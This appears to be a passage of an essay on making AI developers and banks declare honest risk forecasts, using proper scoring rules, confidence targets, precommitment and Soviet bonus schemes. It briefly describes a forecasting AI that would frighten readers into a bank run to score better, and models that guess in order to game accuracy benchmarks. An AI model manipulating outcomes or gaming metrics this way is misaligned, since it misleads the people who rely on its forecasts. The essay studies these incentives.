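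Delaying when a weaker standard takes effect would do more. If meeting the old standard would hold up a release by two months, at €50 million a month, weakening it just before launch saves the company €100 million, whether or not it has learned anything. If the weaker standard applied only from the next model onwards, the company would save nothing on the current one and have little reason to rush the change. A company with a sound argument would still benefit later, though it might first have to spend €100 million on a precaution it no longer believed in. Regulators could allow exceptions when an outside reviewer agreed that the old rule was harmful or impossible to follow.

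Delay wouldn't stop a company from permanently weakening its standards. To judge such a change, it helps to use Sarfati and Vilfort's distinction and ask whether the company would have made the same change if its model had passed comfortably. A new study of how attackers work could justify a change regardless of the model's score. If a company concludes that a threshold was "too cautious" just after its model crosses it, that claim needs stronger evidence, preferably from fresh tests like those that confirmed the effect of answer format.

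Readers can also learn from the direction of past revisions. If a company were equally likely to learn that a threshold was too strict or too lenient, the chance that eight revisions in a row would all loosen its rules would be 1 in 256. A company that deliberately started out cautious could fairly expect to loosen its rules more often than it tightened them, but it would have to say so in the first version.

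## How do scoring rules penalise an over-optimistic forecast?

A scoring rule can penalise a developer for announcing a risk estimate that is too low. Preregistration does not do this, although it stops the developer from choosing its threshold after it sees the results. Under a scoring rule, the developer states a probability, for example a 1% chance that its system will cause a serious incident in its first year, and a formula later computes a score from the forecast and the outcome. The score can determine a payment or simply be published.

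An obvious formula, a penalty proportional to the forecast's error, rewards dishonesty. Suppose the developer pays €1 million times the gap between its forecast and the outcome, where an incident counts as 1 and no incident as 0. If it believes the risk is 5% and reports 5%, it pays €950,000 after an incident and €50,000 otherwise, or €95,000 on average. If it reports 0%, the most flattering forecast, it pays €1 million after an incident and nothing otherwise, or €50,000 on average, which is less than it would expect to pay with any other forecast.

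*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows the same fault in 16,015 real forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five computer simulations. The simulations agreed too closely, and actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as their spread suggested. Four sound scores were best when the forecaster widened the spread to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its original size. A "linear" score, which is proportional to the forecast's probability density at the actual value, was best when the forecaster shrank the spread to a twentieth of its original size.

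### Two scores that favour honesty

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work writes scores as losses, so lower is better, although Gneiting and Raftery write them as rewards.

The best-known proper score is the Brier score, which squares the gap. If the developer reports *r* and the outcome is *x* (1 for an incident, 0 for none), its loss is (*x* − *r*)². A developer that believes the probability is *p* expects

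*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecast *r* does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *r* = *p*, so a forecaster does best by honestly reporting *p*.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln *r* if the incident happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. The table compares the two scores for a developer that believes the risk is 5% and considers reporting 1%.

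| | Brier, reports 5% | Brier, reports 1% | Logarithmic, reports 5% | Logarithmic, reports 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if no incident | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Loss if incident | 0.9025 | 0.9801 | 2.996 | 4.605 |
| Expected loss | 0.0475 | 0.0491 | 0.199 | 0.240 |

If the true risk is 5%, reporting 1% raises the expected loss by 0.0016 under the Brier score and by about 0.041 under the logarithmic score. Reporting 9% also raises the expected Brier loss by 0.0016, because the increase depends only on the size of the error. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 9% raises the expected loss by only 0.011, about a quarter of the increase from reporting 1%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better deterrent to optimism about rare events.

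Under the logarithmic score, a developer that forecasts a 0% chance of an incident and then has one incurs an infinite loss. A receiver that bases payments on the score therefore needs to set a minimum forecast. With a minimum of 0.1%, the largest loss from an incident is 6.9 (−ln 0.001).

Both penalties are small. If the developer pays €1 million times its Brier score, reporting 1% costs it an extra €1,600 on average. It would happily pay that to win a big customer or, where approval also depends on the report, a licence.

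### The curve behind every proper score

A receiver can design a proper score to suit its needs. The statistician Leonard Savage described the whole family in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper loss for a yes-or-no event has the form

loss = −*G*(*r*) − *G*′(*r*)(*x* − *r*),

where *G* is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and *G*′ is its slope.

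To see why this works, draw the tangent to the curve at the reported probability *r*. The developer's expected loss is minus the height of that tangent at its true belief *p*. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the highest tangent at *p* is the one that touches the curve there. The developer gets it by reporting *p*. Any other report costs

*G*(*p*) − *G*(*r*) − *G*′(*r*)(*p* − *r*),

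the vertical gap at *p* between the curve and the tangent drawn at *r*. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence.

The Brier score comes from *G*(*r*) = *r*² − *r*, and the gap is (*p* − *r*)². (Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.) The logarithmic score comes from *G*(*r*) = *r* ln *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*), and the gap is

*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

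With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.01, this gives the 0.041 above.

The more sharply the curve bends, the larger the penalty for a small misreport. The Brier curve has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while the logarithmic curve has a curvature of 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)) at probability *r*, which is 4 at 50%, 21 at 5% and 101 at 1%. A regulator that cares mainly about the difference between 1% and 5% should choose a curve that bends most in that range.

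### How long a record it takes

A proper score favours honest forecasts on average. But if a release carries a 5% risk of an incident, a developer that forecasts 1% scores better than one that forecasts 5% whenever nothing goes wrong, which is 95% of the time. Over 20 such releases, there is a 36% chance of no incident at all, in which case the over-optimistic developer ends up with the better result under either score.

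The logarithmic score directly measures how fast the evidence builds up. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores equals the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the record is under one forecast than under the other. The honest forecast's lead grows by 0.041 per release on average, so it takes an average of 73 releases to reach a Bayes factor of 20, which requires a gap of ln 20, or about 3.0. Because of luck, the honest forecast would have reached that level after 73 releases only about half the time.

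The record must cover roughly 200 independent releases under the logarithmic score, or 320 under the Brier score, for the honest forecast to have a 95% chance of the better total score. No developer releases that many frontier models. A regulator could pool the records of many developers, which would show whether the industry is too optimistic but not which companies are.

Scoring rules penalise understatement much less when the event is rarer. If a developer believes a risk is 1 in 10,000 and reports 1 in 50,000, the same factor of five, the expected penalty falls to 0.00008 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000000064 under the Brier score. Reaching a Bayes factor of 20 against the reported figure would take about 37,000 releases. Scoring therefore suits events that happen often enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks or the near misses that GovAI wants developers to report. A developer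 that forecasts these well might still be wrong about catastrophes, but a bad record would be a reason to trust its forecasts of both less.

Receivers also need to be careful when they rank developers by Brier score, because a lower score may reflect a safer product rather than a more truthful company. An honest forecast of 1% has an expected loss of 0.0099, compared with 0.0475 for an honest forecast of 5%. Forecasters often correct for this with a "skill score", which measures improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

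### Scoring an amount instead of a probability

A customer may want to know how much damage the refund agent could do in a month. The company could answer with a quantile, such as an amount that it expects the damage to stay below 95% of the time. The quantile score, also known as the pinball score, makes an honest answer the best one. For a declared limit *r*, actual damage *x* and level τ, the loss is

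τ(*x* − *r*) if *x* is above *r*, and (1 − τ)(*r* − *x*) if it is below.

At the 95% level, each euro of damage above the limit costs €0.95 and each euro of unused room below it costs €0.05. Raising the limit by one euro saves €0.95 in the months when damage exceeds it and costs €0.05 in the other months. The savings and costs balance when damage exceeds the limit in 5% of months.

Suppose the company thinks any amount from €0 to €100,000 is equally likely, so its honest limit is €95,000. It expects a loss of €2,375 if it declares that figure and €12,500 if it declares €50,000. Declaring an overly cautious €100,000 raises the expected loss slightly, to €2,500. Bank regulators also penalise firms whose losses exceed a declared limit, though with cruder formulas.

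The company might instead give a range from *l* to *u*. The interval score charges for the width of the range and for misses. If α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, the loss is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome misses the range.

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. Reporting width and coverage separately would be easier to exploit. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of an erratic process using three methods, all of which covered very close to 95% of outcomes. The method with the narrowest average interval, 3.79, had an interval score of 10.64, which was worse than the 9.55 for a method with an average width of 4.00. It kept its average width down by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

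### When the developer chooses the coverage level

The interval score works only if someone other than the developer sets the coverage level. Suppose the developer knows that the amount follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer's lowest expected loss is then 4φ(*z*)/α, where *z* is the upper end of the honest interval and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*.

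| Coverage level | Width of honest interval | Charge per unit missed | Best expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.15 | 200 | 5.78 |
| 95% | 3.92 | 40 | 4.68 |
| 80% | 2.56 | 10 | 3.51 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 4 | 2.54 |

The developer has the same information in every row, yet it can cut its loss from 4.68 to 2.54 by declaring a 50% interval instead of a 95% one. A rival with 80% more uncertainty would score 4.58 with 50% intervals and appear to beat a better-informed developer that used 95% intervals. Because developers declare their own coverage level, this score gives them a reason to set it as low as possible.

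One remedy is for the receiver to fix the level. If a developer must give a 95% interval but submits the narrower 50% interval, its expected loss rises from 4.68 to 13.28. This remedy is simple, and probably enough for a customer that needs only one figure, such as how much money to set aside for mistakes.

The other is to score the whole distribution. The developer states, for every amount *y*, the probability *F*(*y*) that damage will be at most *y*. The continuous ranked probability score then adds up the Brier losses over every possible *y*:

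loss = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − 1{*x* ≤ *y*})² d*y*,

where 1{*x* ≤ *y*} is 1 if the actual damage was at most *y* and 0 otherwise. The developer has no level to choose. In the standard normal example, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.564, and one that claims half the true standard deviation has 0.610.

Under the same method, the refund company could not choose its own threshold for "serious", because it would have to give a probability for damage above every amount, including €1,000 and €10,000. If all thresholds have equal weight, however, an error about a very rare disaster adds little to the total score. Gneiting and Raftery note that whoever designs the score can give more weight to the thresholds that matter most. The receiver should set those weights before the developer submits its forecast, or the developer will argue for weights that favour it.

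### Who should set a confidence target?

Scoring rules have also entered AI testing through attempts to stop language models from guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses never loses by it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes adding a confidence target *t* to each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *c* of being right expects

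*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%.

The question includes the target and the penalty. Otherwise, the model would have to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be, and developers would dispute the grading. When the question includes them, one model can in principle do best at every target, so even an arbitrary or random target is fair.

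*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties for wrong answers on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When only accuracy counted, the precaution lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution and would have done better by never answering.

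Models can learn to follow a stated confidence target, although an earlier attempt failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a training method that rescaled rewards within each group of attempts at a question. If a group contained only wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 9 had the same effect after rescaling as a penalty of 1. With the rescaling removed, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions a small model declined to answer from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The penalty also grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, which made training unstable. Multiplying every score by 1 − *t*, where *t* is the target, caps the penalty at 1 and leaves the best strategy unchanged.

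The target is another declared parameter, and which setting flatters the developer depends on how it presents the score. Kalai and colleagues point out that instead of penalising errors, an examiner can give *t* points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Both versions reward the same behaviour. But take an invented model that is 95% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest, and that always makes the best choice:

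| Target | Average score with a penalty for errors | Average score with credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.93 |

A developer would choose a target of zero if it reports the penalty version and the highest target allowed if it reports the credit version, so the developer shouldn't set the target. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, so the right target depends on the use. A hospital or a lift company can set the target for its own purposes, and a regulator can prescribe one for a class of products.

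For a general-purpose model, the developer should publish results at several prescribed targets. Averaging the credit version over all targets from 0% to 100%, with equal weights, recovers the Brier score. A model that answers whenever the target is below its confidence *c* scores an average of 1 − (1 − *c*)²/2 when it is right and 1/2 − *c*²/2 when it is wrong. Each expression equals minus half the Brier loss plus a constant that depends only on the outcome. Unequal weights give other proper scores, so the receiver can give high targets more weight without relying on a single one.

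Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. A model could therefore do well on a test that states one and still guess freely in ordinary use, so the developer should also report its error rate on questions that don't state a target.

### Developers that dislike risk

A proper score is only guaranteed to reward honest forecasts if the developer cares solely about its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst forecasts whether a project will succeed and earns 100 × (1 − (*r* − *x*)²), where *r* is the reported probability of success and *x* is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes the chance is 75% and says so earns 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, which averages 81.25. Reporting 50% guarantees 75,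 which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer.

Risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%, so it makes a developer overstate a rare danger. Suppose a developer would accept a guaranteed 38% of the maximum payment instead of a coin toss between the full payment and nothing. With the utility function that Liu and Saona use, it would report a 5% risk as about 10%. The error is on the safe side, but the receiver can't tell this report from an honest 10%.

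If the receiver knows how risk-averse the developer is, it can adjust the payments so that the developer's utility, rather than the money, follows a proper score. Liu and Saona give the formula for this utility function, but a regulator would rarely know the developer's degree of risk aversion, which the formula requires. They also prove that if a fixed payment rule keeps honesty optimal for every degree of risk aversion, it can reveal at most whether the developer thinks the event is more or less likely than not. This is nearly useless for serious incidents, since forecasts of 1% and 40% would receive the same payment.

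The regulator can avoid the problem with a lottery, imposing a fixed fine with a probability equal to the Brier loss rather than a fine that varies with the score. After an incident, a developer that had forecast 1% would face the fine with probability 98%, and one that had forecast 5% with probability 90%. Every developer wants the smallest chance of the fine, however much it dislikes risk, so forecasting honestly is again its best choice. Courts might well object to random fines, but random selection for a costly inspection seems easier to defend.

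Lotteries also help with contests, which distort forecasts in the other direction. Suppose a regulator publicly honours only the developer with the best score, and two developers forecast the same incident. One believes the risk is 20% and the other 10%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the incident happens, so it puts its chance of winning at 20%. If it reports 5% instead, it wins if the incident doesn't happen, which raises that chance to 80%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this incentive and a real case of it. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games.

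Witkowski and colleagues prove that no forecasting contest that picks its winner deterministically can make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery instead, with better odds for forecasters whose proper scores beat the average of the others. With a single event, the better forecaster is only somewhat more likely to win. Another version holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This version is almost certain to pick the best forecaster, but only when there are many independent events.

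### Forecasts that change the outcome

A safety forecast may affect the risk it describes. If a developer announces a 5% risk, its customers may add safeguards that reduce the risk to 1%, and the honest forecast will look too pessimistic. If the developer announces 1% instead, they may add none and leave the risk at 5%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run, but none gives the best expected Brier score. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09. The AI would do best by forecasting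 100%, with an expected loss of 0.054, because that forecast would frighten so many readers into withdrawing their money that the chance of a run would reach 94.6%.

Proper scoring rules give better expected scores when outcomes are more predictable. This incentive is mostly useful for a developer whose risk is below 50%, because reducing the risk makes the outcome more predictable. A developer that cuts the true risk from 5% to 1% and reports the change honestly lowers its expected Brier loss by 0.0376. That is more than twenty times the increase in expected loss from reporting 1% while the true risk stays at 5%.

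Oesterheld and colleagues show that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is generally not honest. Its error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence, multiplied by the steepness of the curve *G* and divided by the curvature of *G*. For yes-or-no events with limited influence, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing the right curve, but no curve can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

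Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as the risk with extra safeguards and the risk without them. The forecaster may then lie to steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which one option has a 50% chance of a good result and the other 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first option, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If it claims the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, which is worse but easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56.

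Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A more predictable option improves everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by steering the decision towards it. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then identify its preferred option, but the main result assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used only a toy environment. A safety regulator would need a second forecaster that knows the system about as well as its developer does. This might be an auditor with full access, but not an outsider who sees only the published tests.

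## What happened when firms were asked to declare their own limits and targets?

A regulator with no independent forecast can still check a company's forecast against the company's own results. In July 1995 the US central bank proposed doing this with banks. Each bank would declare the most it would lose by trading over the next few months, set aside that much capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. The proposal, known as precommitment, never became a rule, but Soviet planners used a similar scheme for factory output, and a British energy regulator used one for the cost of power lines.

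### A limit the bank sets for itself

Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or their insurer have to. It is expensive to hold, so a bank would like to declare a small loss, but the penalty discourages this. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), the regulator chooses the interval, perhaps three or six months, and the penalty grows with the gap between the actual loss and the declared one. The Board suggested fines, extra capital requirements or restrictions on trading.

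Let *K* be the declared limit and *L* the actual loss. Holding a dollar of capital costs the bank ρ, and each dollar of loss above the limit brings a penalty of φ. The bank chooses *K* to minimise

ρ*K* + φE[(*L* − *K*)⁺],

where (*L* − *K*)⁺ is the excess loss, or zero if there is none. Raising *K* by a dollar always costs ρ, and saves φ whenever the loss exceeds the limit. The two balance when

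P(*L* > *K*) = ρ/φ.

If capital costs 5% and the penalty is $5 per dollar of excess, the bank does best with a limit it has a 1% chance of breaching (0.05/5). The regulator can aim for that 1% without knowing what the bank owns or how risky it is. In an invented example, a bank's trading results follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $100 million.

| Declared limit | Chance of breach | Cost of capital | Expected penalty | Total cost |
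|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 16% | $5.0 million | $41.7 million | $46.7 million |
| $233 million | 1% | $11.6 million | $1.7 million | $13.3 million |
| $400 million | 0.003% | $20.0 million | almost nothing | $20.0 million |

A bank with results twice as variable would declare $465 million. The bank's cost is the pinball score in another form, since it equals φ times the pinball loss at level 1 − ρ/φ, plus ρ*L*, which doesn't depend on the declaration.

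The Board hoped banks would consider more than their statistical models. A bank that can sell its positions quickly when prices fall needs less capital than one that can't, even if both own the same assets today. The Chicago Fed's *Bank Capital for Market Risk* (1996) adds that each bank could choose the cheapest way to stay within its limit, whether by holding more capital, hedging better or taking less risk.

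However, a single penalty rate doesn't suit every bank. At $5 per dollar, a bank whose capital costs 10% instead of 5% would accept a 2% chance of a breach. In *Commentary*, a review of the debate, Federal Reserve official Parkinson (1998) points out that the right penalty depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators can't observe.

*Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking* (Kobayakawa, 1998) showed that a riskier bank may even declare less capital than a safer one. Suppose one bank has a 2% chance of losing $100 million, another has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion, and neither faces any other losses. With the same 5% cost of capital and $5 penalty per dollar of excess loss, the first bank declares $100 million. The second declares nothing, because holding $1 billion of capital would cost it $50 million, while it expects to pay only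 $25 million in penalties. The rule controls how often losses exceed the limit, so a rare enough disaster doesn't affect the limit a bank chooses.

Kobayakawa's remedy is a menu that pairs different amounts of capital with different penalty rates. Parkinson objects that regulators would need to know a lot about banks' opportunities and costs to set the pairs correctly. Kobayakawa concedes this, and also finds cases where the menu does no better than a well-chosen single rate.

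### Ten banks and no losses

The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, organised a trial that ran from October 1996 to September 1997. Ten banks took part, including Chase Manhattan, Citicorp, J.P. Morgan, Fuji Bank and Swiss Bank Corporation. Before each quarter, every bank told its regulator how much capital it would commit, and afterwards it reported its trading profit or loss. Considine (1998), in *Pilot Exercise*, reports that no bank lost more than it had committed, and that the banks considered precommitment a workable replacement for the existing rules.

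The trial is very weak evidence that the banks chose prudent limits. As Parkinson notes, no bank lost money in any quarter, so all of them would have passed even with a commitment of zero. Their profits ranged from 0.42 to 6.60 times the capital they committed. The reported results also included brokerage fees and the margins banks earn by dealing with customers, and this income can hide a loss on a bank's own bets.

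Even if the banks had reported a mixture of profits and losses, four quarters would have been too short to settle much. Ten banks over four quarters give 40 results. If each result had a 5% chance of being a breach, five times the target in the example above, and the results were independent, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no breaches. Banks trade in the same markets, so the true chance was probably higher.

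The trial also didn't test a fine. The banks assumed that the only penalty for a breach would be public disclosure, and argued that this was the right penalty. In American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed*, Considine, then president of the Clearing House, said after the first quarter that the banks had been conservative because they didn't want their peers or regulators to see them run through their capital. Yet the final report says that the banks generally committed much less than the official rules would have required. The banks took this to mean that the official requirement was excessive. It could equally mean that embarrassment is a weak penalty. The banks made steady profits that year, so the trial can't show which explanation is right.

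The commitments were also hard to compare. In every quarter, one bank's ratio of profit to committed capital was at least six times another's. The banks attributed such differences to their trading portfolios, their appetite for risk and their views on what capital is for. They hadn't shared the underlying data with one another, and suggested that regulators might be able to explain more. If AI developers declared their own limits, a receiver would have the same trouble telling whether a difference reflected a safer system or a more relaxed developer.

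### Penalties that nobody can collect

Limited liability weakens the penalty where a regulator most needs it. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $300 million in total, the bank has declared a limit of $100 million, and the penalty is $5 for every dollar over that limit.

| Trading loss | Penalty owed | Money left to pay it | Penalty collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | $100 million | $180 million | $100 million |
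| $140 million | $200 million | $160 million | $160 million |
| $200 million | $500 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $300 million | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |

Beyond a certain point, a larger loss brings a smaller penalty. The threat of a penalty can also encourage a bank to gamble halfway through a quarter. A bank that has already lost $140 million knows the penalty will take everything its shareholders have left. If it now bets $100 million on a coin toss and wins, its loss shrinks to $40 million, it pays no penalty, and the shareholders keep $260 million. If it loses, they end up with nothing, as they would have without the bet. The Chicago Fed describes the same temptation for a bank close to failure, and says the proposal would avoid it by admitting only well-capitalised banks.

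Kupiec and O'Brien, who devised precommitment, analysed this weakness in *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997). They model a bank with insured deposits. The insurer repays depositors if the bank fails, so shareholders keep the winnings from a gamble and pass part of the losses to the insurer. This subsidy grows with the bank's risk. A penalty for trading losses reduces the subsidy, but the regulator can't collect it from an insolvent bank. Kupiec and O'Brien prove that if a bank can raise capital freely and buy securities of unlimited risk, the penalty can work only if the bank also has profitable loans to make. Without such loans, the bank either has no reason to gamble or gains so much from gambling that no penalty deters it.

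Kupiec and O'Brien's numerical examples, which assume that raising capital is costly, are more encouraging. For twelve hypothetical banks, a penalty of $1 per dollar of excess loss cut the total subsidy by 69%, while the banks' share value fell by less than 4%. A penalty of $2 cut the subsidy by 85%, and $3 by 86%. Most of the remaining subsidy went to a minority of banks that kept gambling. Kupiec and O'Brien conclude that some banks would need direct supervision, and warn that a bank could move the same risk from its trading book to its loans, where the penalty doesn't apply.

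*Bank Capital Standards for Market Risk* (Marshall and Venkataraman, 1997), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, was more favourable to precommitment. It found that precommitment produced the best possible outcome, or close to it, under most reasonable assumptions, whereas fixed requirements often made banks hold inefficiently large amounts of capital. The penalty needed depended on franchise value, the part of a bank's worth that disappears if it fails. A bank with a lot to lose needed a penalty below 5% of the excess loss, while one with little to lose could need more than 30%. But Marshall and Venkataraman assumed that the regulator could see each bank's franchise value and set the penalty to match. Kupiec and O'Brien thought this impractical, because the regulator would have to know each bank almost as well as an insider. They suggested basing the penalty rate on a bank's overall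 capital, which the regulator can observe, with lower rates for banks that hold more.

Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre-Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, concludes that the scheme works only if banks have unlimited capital and can't fail, in which case it isn't needed. That seems right about losses large enough to destroy a bank. But it is too harsh as a verdict on the whole idea, since some losses are worth preventing even though the bank would survive to pay for them. In the table above, the penalty works up to a loss of about $133 million.

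Limited liability also protects the people who make the decisions. Shareholders pay the fine, but the bank usually can't cut its traders' pay below zero. *Value at Risk and Precommitment* (Daripa and Varotto, 1998) shows that this need not matter if managers care only about pay, since shareholders can then write contracts that give them the right incentives. If managers also want to become stars by making spectacular profits, controlling them tightly would reduce shareholders' profit too much, so shareholders tolerate some very risky bets.

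Daripa and Varotto propose a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's wealth. A bank that breached its limit would have to follow fixed rules for several periods before it could set its own limit again. A manager who enjoys taking risks would then hesitate to gamble, because losing would mean less freedom later. The penalty works only on managers who expect to stay in the job for some time.

A regulator may also fail to enforce its penalties. The Board wanted to keep the right to suspend them during a general market crisis, but not just to spare one bank a very costly penalty. That distinction might be hard to maintain in practice, because officials would come under pressure to waive any fine that threatened to bankrupt a bank. Banks that expected a waiver would have less reason to declare an honest limit.

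### The rule that regulators adopted instead

The US rule that took effect in 1997 relies on value at risk, the loss that a bank's own model estimates it will rarely exceed. Under the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), the model estimates the loss over ten days at 99% confidence. In the agencies' proposal, the main capital requirement for general market movements was three times the average of this figure over the previous 60 days, or the previous day's figure if that was higher. The regulator, rather than the bank, fixes the confidence level, the period and the multiplier.

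The bank backtests the model by comparing each day's trading result with its one-day value at risk over the last 250 business days. A day with a loss above the estimate counts as an exception. An accurate 99% model should have about 2.5 exceptions a year. If there are five or more, regulators presume the model is inaccurate and raise the multiplier from three towards a maximum of four.

The test is often wrong in both directions. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more. A model whose losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44% chance of producing four or fewer. The Basel committee of international bank supervisors therefore chose green, yellow and red zones over a single pass mark, according to *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank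 (SAMA). Results in the yellow zone are consistent with either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

The higher multiplier alone doesn't remove a bank's incentive to understate its risk. Suppose a bank reports half its true value at risk. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about 31 exceptions a year and face the maximum multiplier of four. It must then hold capital equal to 4 × ½ = 2 times its true value at risk, while an honest bank must hold three times. The dishonest bank therefore holds a third less capital, even after regulators have caught it. The deterrent must be the supervisors' power to inspect the model and demand a better one.

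Backtesting also ignores the size of an exception. A loss one dollar above the estimate counts the same as a loss of ten times the estimate, and several commenters asked the agencies to take severity into account. Precommitment would have accounted for severity, because its penalty grows with the excess. But backtesting produces 250 observations a year, while precommitment would produce two or four, and a large bank can usually afford a somewhat higher capital requirement without failing.

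Bad timing seems to have done more than any theoretical objection to stop precommitment. The Board published it on the same day as its proposal to use value at risk, which the other countries on the Basel Committee had just agreed on. Any change would have needed the committee's approval. Casellina, Pandolfo and Quagliariello write in *Applying the Pre-Commitment Approach to bottom up stress tests* that large banks liked precommitment, some smaller ones had reservations, and the Federal Reserve dropped it as an official position. In 1998 Parkinson reported that the committee wasn't actively considering precommitment and that most regulators expected the new rule to work well.

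The proposal also lacked an agreed penalty. The Clearing House banks called the penalty the most important open question and wanted it limited to disclosure. Parkinson suggested a compromise in which a bank could choose a capital requirement below three times its value at risk, subject to a minimum. If its losses exceeded the requirement it chose, the bank would return to the standard rule for an extended period, with a multiplier above three. This would have rewarded banks for a good record as well as punishing them for a bad one.

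Casellina and colleagues have since revived the idea for stress tests, in which European banks estimate their own losses in an imagined recession. They would charge for the squared difference between a bank's forecast and its actual loan losses, whether the forecast was too high or too low, and take the money from the responsible manager's bonus. Because an imagined recession has no actual losses, they would score the bank's forecast for the coming year instead, assuming that a model that is good in normal times is equally good in a crisis.

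### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they had good reason to understate rather than overstate what their factories could produce. In the early 1970s, a scheme let managers revise their own targets and rewarded them for ambitious ones. The economist Martin Weitzman explained its logic in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976).

The planners first suggest a target and a bonus for meeting it. The manager then declares a target, and three coefficients determine the final bonus:

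- β is the amount the bonus rises for each unit that the manager adds to the suggested target.
- α is the extra bonus for each unit produced above the declared target.
- γ is the deduction for each unit by which output falls short of it.

The scheme requires α < β < γ. Suppose the planners suggest 100 units and a bonus of 10,000 roubles, with α = 40, β = 60 and γ = 100, and the manager knows the factory can produce 120.

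| Declared target | Adjustment for the declaration | Adjustment for the result | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | +800 | 10,800 roubles |
| 120 | +1,200 | none | 11,200 roubles |
| 140 | +2,400 | −2,000 | 10,400 roubles |

The manager does best by declaring 120. For each unit below that, the manager gives up 60 roubles to gain 40, and for each unit above it, gains 60 but then loses 100.

If output is uncertain, adding one unit to the target earns β. It costs α if the factory would have beaten the target anyway and γ if it falls short. The manager therefore raises the target until β = α × P(success) + γ × P(shortfall), which gives

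P(shortfall) = (β − α)/(γ − α).

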